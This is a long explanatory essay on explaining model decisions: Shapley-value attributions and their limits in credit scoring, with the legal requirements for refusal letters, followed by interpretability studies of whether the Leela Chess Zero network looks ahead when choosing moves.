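Two factors can be added in only two orders. Under the interventional method, income lowers the expected score by 50 in both orders and postcode never changes it, so income gets −50 and postcode gets 0. Under the observational method, income lowers the score by 50 if it comes first, and postcode then doesn't change it. If postcode comes first, it lowers the score by 48, and income lowers it by the remaining 2. Averaging over the two orders gives −26 for income and −24 for postcode, so the observational method assigns almost half of Lucie's lost points to postcode, which the scorecard ignores.

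### True to the model or to the data

Both values are calculated correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats them as answers to different questions. The interventional value measures how the output would change if someone forced a factor to its baseline value. The observational value measures how our expectation of the output should change when we learn the factor. Lucie's score would still be 550 if she moved to a richer district on the same income, so the interventional value of her postcode is 0. Its observational value is −24 because her postcode helps predict her score.

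Chen and colleagues found the same difference in real data. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional method assigned body mass index no credit, while the observational method assigned it some because it correlates with the other factors. They think the observational method can be useful when researchers care more about the world than about the model. In a simulation using gene data from leukaemia patients, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, and the observational method identified more of those genes than the interventional method did.

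They recommend the interventional method for a bank explaining a refusal. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's factors by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting at the top of the list. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, but the test was bound to favour that method. In a linear model, a factor's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, and resetting the factor to the average changes the prediction by exactly that amount.

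The interventional method has a drawback in more complex models. Drawing factors independently can produce files that no applicant would submit, such as one with a very low income and a very expensive postcode. A scorecard handles such a file like any other, but a network that wasn't trained on similar files might return almost anything, and its output would still count towards Lucie's attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas and colleagues prefer the observational method in risk management for this reason, while Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional method for almost all purposes because the observational one treats association as causation. Janzing's recommendation seems right for Lucie, because she wants to know what lowered her score and her postcode didn't lower it.

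### When either factor would have been enough

Imagine that a bank refuses a loan to anyone who has heavy debts or has recently missed a payment, and that both are true of Lucie. If either one were not true, the bank would still refuse her because of the other. So if we test for dependence by changing one factor at a time, neither factor mattered, even though she would get the loan if both were changed.

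Shapley values avoid this odd result. If we start with an applicant who has neither problem and add the problems one at a time, the first turns an approval into a refusal and the second makes no difference. Each problem comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the responsibility. This is a sensible way to divide it, but a different bank could produce the same split.

| Rule for refusal | Debts only | Missed payment only | Both | Credit for each |
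|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem is enough | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | ½ |
| Both problems are needed | Approve | Approve | Refuse | ½ |

Lucie could get the loan at the second bank by paying off her debts, but doing so would change nothing by itself at the first. A letter attributing half of the refusal to her debts would be correct at both banks, so she couldn't tell from it which bank had refused her. The taxonomy's account of interventional values is also too simple for models like these, because forcing her debts to their baseline changes nothing at the first bank even though their value is one half.

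We can still reasonably say that the first bank's model weighs both factors, since each leads to a refusal when the other is absent. To explain the decision to Lucie, the bank should report the smallest sets of changes that would reverse it. With 30 factors, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three to try, which is little work for a computer.

These tests can't show whether both factors were at work in her case. A program might check debts first and stop as soon as it finds a reason to refuse, without ever checking her payments. Only a record of the program's run would settle this, as with the chess program that had two routines for suggesting a queen move. Neural networks usually process all their inputs together, so both factors could well affect the hidden states. To test this, a researcher could patch the states for debts and missed payments separately, then together.

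### Tests that prefer different explanations

Two methods may give Lucie different explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests they discuss come from DeYoung and colleagues, who designed them for models that classify text. To test sufficiency, a researcher keeps only the factors an explanation cites and checks whether the model's output stays the same. To test comprehensiveness, the researcher removes those factors and checks whether the output changes.

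The conflict is easy to see when a refusal is overdetermined. Suppose a model's probability of refusal rises from zero by 60 percentage points if an applicant has heavy debts, a missed payment or both, and by another 30 points if the credit history is short. Lucie has all three, so her probability of refusal is 90 per cent. One explanation cites only her debts, and another cites only her short history.

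| Explanation | Refusal if only this factor remains | Refusal if only this factor goes |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 60% | 90% |
| Short history | 30% | 60% |

The debts do better on sufficiency because they come closer to producing the 90 per cent by themselves. The short history does better on comprehensiveness because removing it makes a difference, while removing the debts makes none. The Shapley values don't rank either above the other, since each of the three problems gets 30 points.

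Shanklin and colleagues also consider infidelity, the average squared difference between the changes an attribution predicts and the changes that occur. In Lucie's case, the Shapley values predict that removing her debts will lower the probability by 30 points, but it doesn't change. They also predict that removing both the debts and the missed payment will lower it by 60 points, which is correct. The attribution therefore looks poor if a researcher removes factors one at a time and better if the test includes pairs.

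Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that people have to justify how they complete it by what the explanation is for. This seems right. Comprehensiveness is more useful if Lucie wants to know what to change first, while sufficiency is more useful if an auditor wants to know whether her debts alone could have led to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to a US bank's proposal to choose the reasons in its refusal letters using a version of Shapley values with a fixed baseline. They find that the legal setting supports some of the proposal's choices and leaves others open.

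### Two models with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each factor, each factor gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each factor along a path from a baseline to the case being explained.

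The problem arises even in a model whose only input is income. In the example below, the five incomes are equally common and Lucie earns 25,000.

| Income | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 540 | 550 | 560 | 650 | 700 |
| Score from model B | 560 | 550 | 540 | 650 | 700 |

Both models have an average score of 600 and give Lucie 550. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore assign −50 to her income in both models, because no other factor accounts for the difference. But raising her income to 30,000 would raise her score by 10 points in model A and lower it by 10 in model B. The −50 measures how far her score is below average, not how a pay rise would change it.

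Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any factor in any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. For any attribution to the factor and any way the output could vary near the applicant's value, some model in the class has both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than chance. For example, she might have a rule for telling from an attribution whether a pay rise would lower the score. If the rule is guaranteed to detect at least 70 per cent of the models in which it would, it can't also be guaranteed to clear more than 30 per cent of the models in which a pay rise would help, so she could do as well by tossing a coin weighted to land heads 70 per cent of the time.

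Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results. But in a credit model whose only input is income, an applicant with an exactly average score would get an attribution of zero for income, however steeply the score changed around his income.

The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee across all the models in a class, and training might rarely produce the models on which they fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals and one of chess outcomes. They trained ten networks on each and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a factor would increase the output, and which factors the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost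 all the tests. Simpler methods, such as measuring how steeply the output changes at the applicant's own values, did better on some of the tabular data, but not reliably. No method did much better than chance on images.

This gives no reason to doubt the −50 on the original scorecard, because the methods they studied work correctly on linear models. With such a model, Lucie can also use the weight of 40 to work out what a pay rise would do. For other models, they recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model many times to find out. In their example with ten factors, the question is whether a 5 per cent change could move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the factors do, about 20,000 runs will detect such a sensitivity over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. With one factor, their formula gives a detection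 rate of 92 per cent after five runs. A bank could easily do either number of runs, but the number needed grows very quickly as factors are added.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later proved a related limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated factors. It also reports that attributions to groups can succeed where attributions to separate factors fail. At the bank where either problem was enough for a refusal, an explanation could attribute the whole refusal to Lucie's debts and missed payment together, but it would still have to add that she must deal with both.

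### Equally good models with different reasons

A bank could have used a different scorecard for Lucie:

score = 600 + 33⅓ × postcode

With a postcode at −1.5, she again scores 550. If income and postcode predict default equally well, the bank has no statistical reason to prefer either scorecard. But the interventional method attributes all 50 lost points to her income on the first scorecard and to her postcode on the second.

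The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on a problem. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that models in this set often produce conflicting attributions, and that advice about what to change often fails to carry over from one model to another. For example, if the bank replaced the income scorecard with the postcode scorecard, Lucie could get a large pay rise and still score 550.

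Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a short proof about strongly correlated factors. The income scorecard ranks income above postcode, and the postcode scorecard does the reverse. No ranking can be faithful (follow the scorecard the bank is using), stable (stay the same if training happens to produce the other scorecard) and complete (put one factor above the other) at the same time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. Their main example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. They say that retraining it with a different random seed can change which of the two ranks higher about half the time.

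Their solution is to average the attributions over at least 25 models and to report a tie if two factors can't be separated. For Lucie, averaging over the two scorecards gives −25 for income and −25 for postcode. These are close to the −26 and −24 from the observational method because both methods describe what the data support rather than what one model did.

The paper also overstates its case when it calls a refusal letter citing income "a coin flip". Chance may have decided which model the bank ended up with, but only one model scored Lucie, and we can ask what lowered her score in that model. If a bank assigns applications at random to two loan officers with different priorities, the officer who refuses Lucie still has reasons for doing so. The paper's main proof is also about how important factors are in a model overall, whereas a letter has to explain one decision. It is a preprint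 by independent researchers. A computer has checked its proofs, but the paper misdescribes Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when in fact SHAP has both.

Multiplicity does create a problem about justification. An applicant with an income of −1.25 and an average postcode would score 550 on the income scorecard and 600 on the postcode scorecard, so a bank with a cut-off of 560 would refuse her if it used the first and approve her if it used the second. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". She might accept that her income explains the refusal and still object that she would have got the loan under an equally accurate model. In philosophers' terms, the bank has told her the explanatory reason but may have no normative reason for preferring the income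 scorecard.

### Can a model with no race input weigh race?

Lenders often leave race out of a model's inputs, but other inputs may carry information about it. Shapley values don't show whether such a model weighs race. The interventional value of race is always zero, because there is no race input to change. The observational value is usually not zero, because race correlates with inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could help detect a model that implicitly depends on a sensitive factor, though they note that simpler checks, such as correlation analysis, also exist. But observational values gave postcode almost half the points in the scorecard that used only income, and they would likewise give some to race wherever average incomes differ between racial groups. Nearly every credit model would therefore count as weighing race by this standard.

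There is a real difference between a model that uses income and a model that works out an applicant's race. Imagine a network that combines postcodes and shopping habits into a hidden state g, which runs from 0 to 1 and closely tracks how likely an applicant is to belong to a minority. The network's score is

600 + 40 × income − 30 × g

Of two applicants with average incomes, one with a g of 0.9 scores 573 and one with a g of 0.1 scores 597. The network has no input for race, but if g represents race, it is natural to say that the network weighs race. The income scorecard may also give minority applicants lower scores on average, which may be unjust, but it does so by weighing their incomes.

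Researchers can tell the two apart by probing the hidden states for race, removing what they find and checking whether decisions change. If done carelessly, this test would also suggest that the income scorecard weighs race. Suppose that there are equal numbers of minority and majority applicants, with average incomes of −0.5 and 0.5 respectively. A probe could then predict race from the income term better than chance. Removing that information by moving both groups to the same average would give every minority applicant 20 more points and everyone else 20 fewer. Decisions would change even though the scorecard weighs only income.

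A better test compares applicants with the same income. The income scorecard has the same internal values for all of them, so no probe can predict their race. In the network, g still differs between them, and setting it to 0.5 for everyone gives both applicants with average incomes a score of 585. The 24-point gap disappears, while applicants with different incomes still get different scores. This would be good evidence that the network uses information about race that it doesn't need for judging income.

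The researcher has to decide which factors to hold constant. If she compared only applicants who matched on every input, including postcodes and shopping habits, g would also be the same for all of them and the test could never detect anything. Choosing what to match on amounts to deciding which factors a lender may legitimately consider, and she can't determine that from the activations.

It may also be unclear whether g represents an applicant's race, the racial make-up of the neighbourhood or the default rate there. Researchers could separate default rate from the two racial factors by comparing neighbourhoods with the same default rate but different racial make-ups. The difference between the two racial factors may matter less for a mortgage in the United States. Regulation B is the federal rule against discrimination in lending. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's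 *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a lender may not discriminate because of an applicant's race or the race of other residents near the property offered as collateral.

The nearest published case is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which uses interpretability to address unfairness in language models used for hiring. A hiring model, like a lending model, can treat applicants differently by race without being told their race, since a CV may contain names, schools and addresses. But a language model has learned from a lot of text in which people discuss race, so it is more likely than a scoring network to have a distinct state for it. Evidence from hiring would therefore carry over more easily to language models that act as loan officers than to SmartCredit, and someone would have to test SmartCredit itself to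 find out whether it has a state like g.

### What the law accepts as a reason

When a US lender refuses an application, it must disclose the principal reasons. According to the CFPB commentary, these must relate to factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. A letter that cited Lucie's postcode based on the observational −24 would be improper because the scorecard doesn't use postcodes. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

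The commentary allows various methods for choosing reasons and describes two. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. Or it can use the average of all applicants, which on a linear scorecard amounts to ranking the interventional Shapley values. The choice can change the main reason, as these shortfalls in points show:

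| Lucie's shortfall compared with | Debts | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at or just above the pass mark | 30 | 20 |
| All applicants | 35 | 45 |

One method ranks Lucie's debts first and the other ranks her credit history first. A letter could mention both, but the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so when a model has many factors, the choice of method may determine which ones Lucie is told about.

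The CFPB had also issued two circulars on algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms, and *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that lenders could rely on a standard checklist only if the reasons they ticked were specific and the principal ones. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The commentary, which the bureau last amended with effect from July 2026, still requires lenders to give the actual reasons.

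In the European Union, the leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough (case C-203/22, summarised in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

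The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This works well for the income scorecard, because the bank can tell Lucie what income would have got her a loan. The bank that refuses people for either heavy debts or a missed payment would have to consider changing both factors together. If it changed them only one at a time, it would truthfully tell her that neither made any difference.

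## Whether a chess network chooses a move because of what it foresees

In one chess puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A person who gives up the knight has normally foreseen the rook's move and would cite it as the reason. Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, also finds the knight move. Researchers have looked inside its neural network to find out whether the later rook move plays any part in the choice.

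### Playing with and without a search

Leela's network produces two outputs for any position. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, and the value output gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. People often call these the policy network and the value network, although in Leela they share almost all their layers. In normal play, a separate program combines them in a tree search. The program simulates moves, using the policy output to choose which to try and the value output to rate the resulting positions. It tries a move more often if the policy output gives it a high probability or if it leads to highly rated positions, then plays the move it tried most often.

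When Leela gives up the knight after a search, a researcher can find out fairly easily whether the mate mattered by blocking the branch that contains the rook's move and checking whether the program still gives up the knight. The question is harder to answer for the policy alone, which gets from the board to a move in a single pass without setting up any other position. Even so, a program using only Leela's policy has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, clearly below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

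The policy network learned to match the visit counts of earlier searches, which did look ahead, but this doesn't show whether the network itself does. It may have learned to do something similar in its hidden states, or it may have kept only the results, like a program that plays endgames from a table.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Early work looked for concepts rather than future moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for a wide range of human concepts, from the existence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the mobility of the pieces. AlphaZero had learned only by playing itself, so it couldn't have copied these concepts from human games. The team trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. The probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately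 from the hidden states than from the network's input, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

That is good evidence that the network encodes human chess concepts. To get closer to showing whether it uses them, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from sets of these concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important predictors much later. But a concept can predict an output without affecting it. If players with exposed kings also tend to have badly placed pieces, an exposed king will predict a low value even in a network that responds only to where the pieces are. The researchers acknowledged that their probes measured correlation "and not causation in any forms".

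*Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess network that simulates players of different strengths, treats whether the network encodes information and whether it uses that information as separate questions from the start. The distinction matters because the network's hidden states might represent a good move that it doesn't play when imitating a beginner.

### Looking for the rook's move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network uses information about future moves. Many positions don't require look-ahead, so they selected difficult puzzles from a set of 900,000 from Lichess. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela gave each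 of these moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that there was only one follow-up to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words. Each square has a hidden state in each of the 15 layers. At the end, the network scores a move using only the states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about later moves would also be on the squares involved in those moves. In the knight puzzle, that means h4, where the rook will land. I'll call this the follow-up square.

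They tested the guess by patching. For each puzzle, they made one small change to the board, such as moving a piece, that stopped Leela from favouring the winning move but barely changed the smaller network's output. They then copied the hidden state of a single square from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original position and checked whether the winning move became less likely.

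They also studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. One head, L12H12, often passes information from the follow-up square to the square where the present move lands (from h4 to g6 in the example). It has 4,096 numbers that control how much passes between each pair of squares, and the team set just one of them to zero. Other heads follow the way one type of piece moves. A rook head, for example, connects each square with those a rook could reach from it. For puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up, the team blocked information from leaving the follow-up square through the heads for the type of piece that would land there.

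The effects are in log odds. A fall of 1.88 divides the odds of the winning move by about 6.6, which would take its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. A fall of 0.55 would take it from 50 to 37 per cent.

| Test | Result | Comparison | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the follow-up square in layer 10 | Log odds fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for whichever of 61 other squares matters most | Use |
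| Zero one number in L12H12 | Log odds fall by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles | Zeroing the other 4,095 together does much less | Use |
| Block the heads for the piece that will land there | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect with other pieces' heads or a random square | Use |
| Probe for the follow-up square | 92% correct | 15% for a probe on an untrained network | Encoding |

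The comparisons between squares are the most convincing evidence. Damaging a network almost anywhere might make it play worse, but this network's play suffered much more when the damage was on the square that look-ahead would require. The altered boards also show that the network's choice depends on the present position, but that result was guaranteed, because the team kept only changes that cut the winning move's probability to below 10 per cent.

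In Filan's podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner says that he would be wary of claims about the network's mechanism if he had only the probe. The interventions clearly affect the output, but they need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead. He adds that some puzzles showed no effect.

The results also depend heavily on sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. When the two squares differ, the effects are generally smaller, and in L12H12 zeroing the other 4,095 numbers has a larger effect than zeroing the one expected to matter.

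To count as a representation, the state on h4 would have to be capable of being wrong, and none of this shows that it is. Suppose that a black knight guards h4, so there is no mate, but Leela gives up its own knight anyway. If the state on h4 were the same as in puzzles where the mate works, we could say that Leela had foreseen a mate that wasn't there. Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles Leela gets wrong, since they wouldn't know which mistaken line to look for. This was sensible, but it removed the cases that would best test whether the state can be wrong.

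Another way to test for representation would be to insert a different future move and see whether the network prepares for it. Jenner told Filan that the team had no such result. Subtracting what the probe reads often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes of a similar size. The team did try something related, though not systematically, in a few positions with two ways to begin a mating attack. When they interfered with one, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high, and when they interfered with both, it fell. This is what we would expect if the network represented either attack as sufficient.

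### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the tests to longer lines and reports that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead. Cruz counts both players' moves, starting with the present one, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. His probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on an untrained network.

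He also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that the network handles different types differently. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the follow-up lands on a different square. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head matters much. L12H12 also matters more in positions that lead to mate. It seems to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether that arrangement occurs at the start of a line or two moves later. These results suggest that the mechanism is somewhat general but works only for certain kinds of line.

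Cruz then looked at 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good lines. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. A person choosing between two plans would respond similarly to finding a flaw in one. The result is evidence that Leela uses information about later moves in both lines when it chooses, but Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

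A mechanism found in a network at one setting may not carry over to another, even when the weights are the same. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied a network whose skill level can be changed without retraining. As the level rose, the attention heads that affected knight forks (moves that attack two valuable pieces at once) were on average in deeper layers.

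### When the network doesn't play the winning move

Information about a future win can affect the network without determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

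They repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Probes found the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Zeroing the one number in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In one mate in two, it reduced the move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. So the hidden states encoded the future move, and this information made the winning move more likely, but not likely enough for the network to choose it.

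Like Lucie's ten years in the same job, the coming mate affected the output but can't be the reason for it, because Leela chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues think the later layers favour safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent require a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of them Leela chose a quiet move. To test this, they used handwritten measures of safety from the chess engine Stockfish to work out how to change Leela's hidden states so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. When they made this change at layer 13, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Random changes helped much less.

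This is good evidence that a preference for safety matters, but it doesn't show that the preference overrode the solution in each case. Sacrifices are so common in these puzzles that almost any change towards bolder play should help. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, and in these there was no earlier solution to override. Leela solved 519 more puzzles in total and failed 129 that it had previously got right. Sandmann and colleagues say that they can't describe exactly how the network implements the preference. Like the program in Dennett's story that brought its queen out early, Leela may have no state that means "play safe".

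The researchers ruled out one explanation for the quiet moves, that training might have rewarded them. They ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice, so the quiet move is a mistake by the standard used to train it.

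### A mate in one and an irrelevant pawn

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network's move probabilities in a position where White has a mate in one. White's queen can mate by taking a pawn on h7, because a white bishop on d3 covers that square and Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend it. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and gave 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture.

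The team approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. One feature responds to squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook's path, but not on h7. When the team copied its activation to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent. The network now acted as if the rook defended the pawn, in which case avoiding the capture would have been correct. This is closer to showing representation than the tests on h4 in the knight puzzle, because we can say which fact the altered state got wrong. But the feature seems to represent a fact about the present board.

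The bishop's role was less clear. Blocking the information that three features received from d3 lowered the mating move's probability only to 23.4 per cent. A stronger intervention reversed the features' effects instead of removing them, and lowered the probability to 0.7 per cent. This larger drop is less informative about how the network normally works, because the network would never reverse those effects by itself.

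White's pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet removing it raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent. Deleting only the feature that registers the pawn had almost the same effect, which is strong evidence of dependence and use. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network overestimate its defences and so miss the win. They trace part of the effect to a feature for exchanging queens, but suppressing that feature raised the probability of the mating move by less than 4 percentage points, compared with more than 60 for removing the pawn. Most of the pawn's effect is still unexplained.

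They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves over many positions. Only about 7 per cent of the features on either list were on both. This fits Cruz's evidence that the network processes rival lines in parallel, but it is weak evidence of foresight. The network scores each move from the squares that the piece leaves and lands on, so different moves would depend on largely different features even if the network did not look ahead.

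### The case for pattern recognition

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user p.b., argues that Leela may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it may have learned that moving a knight to g6 often wins when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the king's file. With more training, it could learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

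A network that relied on this pattern would need to keep track of h4. Patching that square would make it play worse, and a probe might well find the square in its hidden states. So it could pass most of Jenner and colleagues' tests without working out what happens after the rook arrives. A defence for Black that never appeared with this pattern in training should distinguish it from a network that looks ahead. The network that looks ahead could still find the defence by combining information about how bishops move and how to block a check, but the one that relied on the pattern would probably miss it.

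To look for the difference, p.b. used composed chess problems, whose positions are unlike those in ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from the website of a German association of problem composers, 1,895 were suitable and had only one winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

Leela solved deeper mates more often than short ones, whereas people find deeper mates harder because they have more to calculate. p.b. suggests that shorter problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to be clever. Leela's estimate of White's winning chances was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30 per cent for those it missed. A player who had seen a forced mate would put the chances near 100 per cent. When White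 was far behind in material, Leela's estimate dropped to around zero even if it had chosen the winning move.

We can use these averages to estimate how often Leela might have foreseen the mate. Suppose it gives White a 100 per cent chance when it foresees the mate and a 30 per cent chance when it doesn't. An average of 40 per cent would then mean that it had foreseen the mate in one solved problem out of seven, since 1/7 × 100 + 6/7 × 30 = 40. The share would be higher if Leela gave White less than 100 per cent when it foresaw the mate, and lower if the solved problems looked better for White for other reasons. p.b. accepts that Leela may rely mostly on recognition and partly on calculation, but thinks the results rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its skill.

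Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural. His team had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles the smaller network could solve. He predicted that on the composed problems, Leela would be less confident and would often get the later moves wrong. He also expected the smaller network to give the right first move a reasonable probability, and his interventions to have weaker effects. Checking these predictions would be a fair test of his explanation. p.b. had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected people to object that this selected puzzles that networks are bad at.

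The two sets of results are compatible. Jenner thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and says the mechanisms his team found seem much less common in random positions. But p.b.'s averages don't explain why the follow-up square matters so much in the selected puzzles. The same information also affected Leela's winning chances in those puzzles. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, according to Jenner and colleagues.

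### Search, look-ahead and reasons

Part of the disagreement is over what "look-ahead" and "search" mean. Jenner distinguishes them in a LessWrong post that has the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). He says that a network looks ahead if it represents future moves along a line and uses them to choose its present move, and that to search, it would also have to compare several lines. His team claimed only look-ahead. Cruz's results with rival lines are some evidence of comparison, but not of the step-by-step calculation that p.b. calls search.

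Jenner and p.b. also disagree about whether recognising patterns and looking ahead are really distinct. Jenner imagines a range of networks. One might know about a single mate on h4, another might apply that knowledge to any rook on the h-file, and another to any piece that can give mate. He puts Leela somewhere between a table of positions and a program that calculates everything. p.b. replies that a broader pattern is still a pattern, and that looking ahead means finding out what is there, even in a combination nobody has played before.

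p.b. proposes a thought experiment to separate the two. Imagine training a network both to choose moves and to say whether a position contains a forced mate. The training for the second task leaves out every example of one tactic, but the training for the first keeps them. Faced with that tactic, a network that looks ahead could follow the moves it knows to the final position and report a mate, whereas p.b. expects one that relies on patterns to fail. Jenner thinks a network might succeed anyway if the two tasks shared most of their layers and the tactic was narrow enough. Success would therefore be hard to interpret, but failure would be fairly strong evidence against look-ahead.

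Whether Leela calculates matters less to the question about reasons than it may seem. p.b. says that in a fast game they would play the knight sacrifice instantly, without needing to look ahead. They would still be sacrificing the knight because it leads to mate, and presumably wouldn't do it if someone pointed out that h4 was guarded. A person can choose a move because of a future mate they recognised without working it out, and I see no reason to require more of a network.

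It matters whether the state on h4 represents "the rook will give mate here" or only "a rook can get here". The second is about the present position. If that is all the network represents, it may choose the knight's move because of features that make a mate possible, without representing the mate. Most of the evidence so far fits either description. The lower winning chances after researchers disabled L12H12 slightly favour the first, because they connect the information with the result of the game. Mistakes would be more informative. If Leela gave up the knight when h4 was guarded, and its estimate of its winning chances rose as though mate were coming, it would be natural to say that it had acted on a mate it wrongly foresaw.

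### Reasons that nobody has named

McGrath and colleagues could probe only for concepts that people already had, but AlphaZero may also choose moves because of features that chess players have no word for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

Researchers looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's hidden states, without using human labels, and drew on its training history to choose complex positions. They then checked that a concept was informative by teaching it to another AI system, and that it was new by mathematically comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones and looking for features that the human games lacked.

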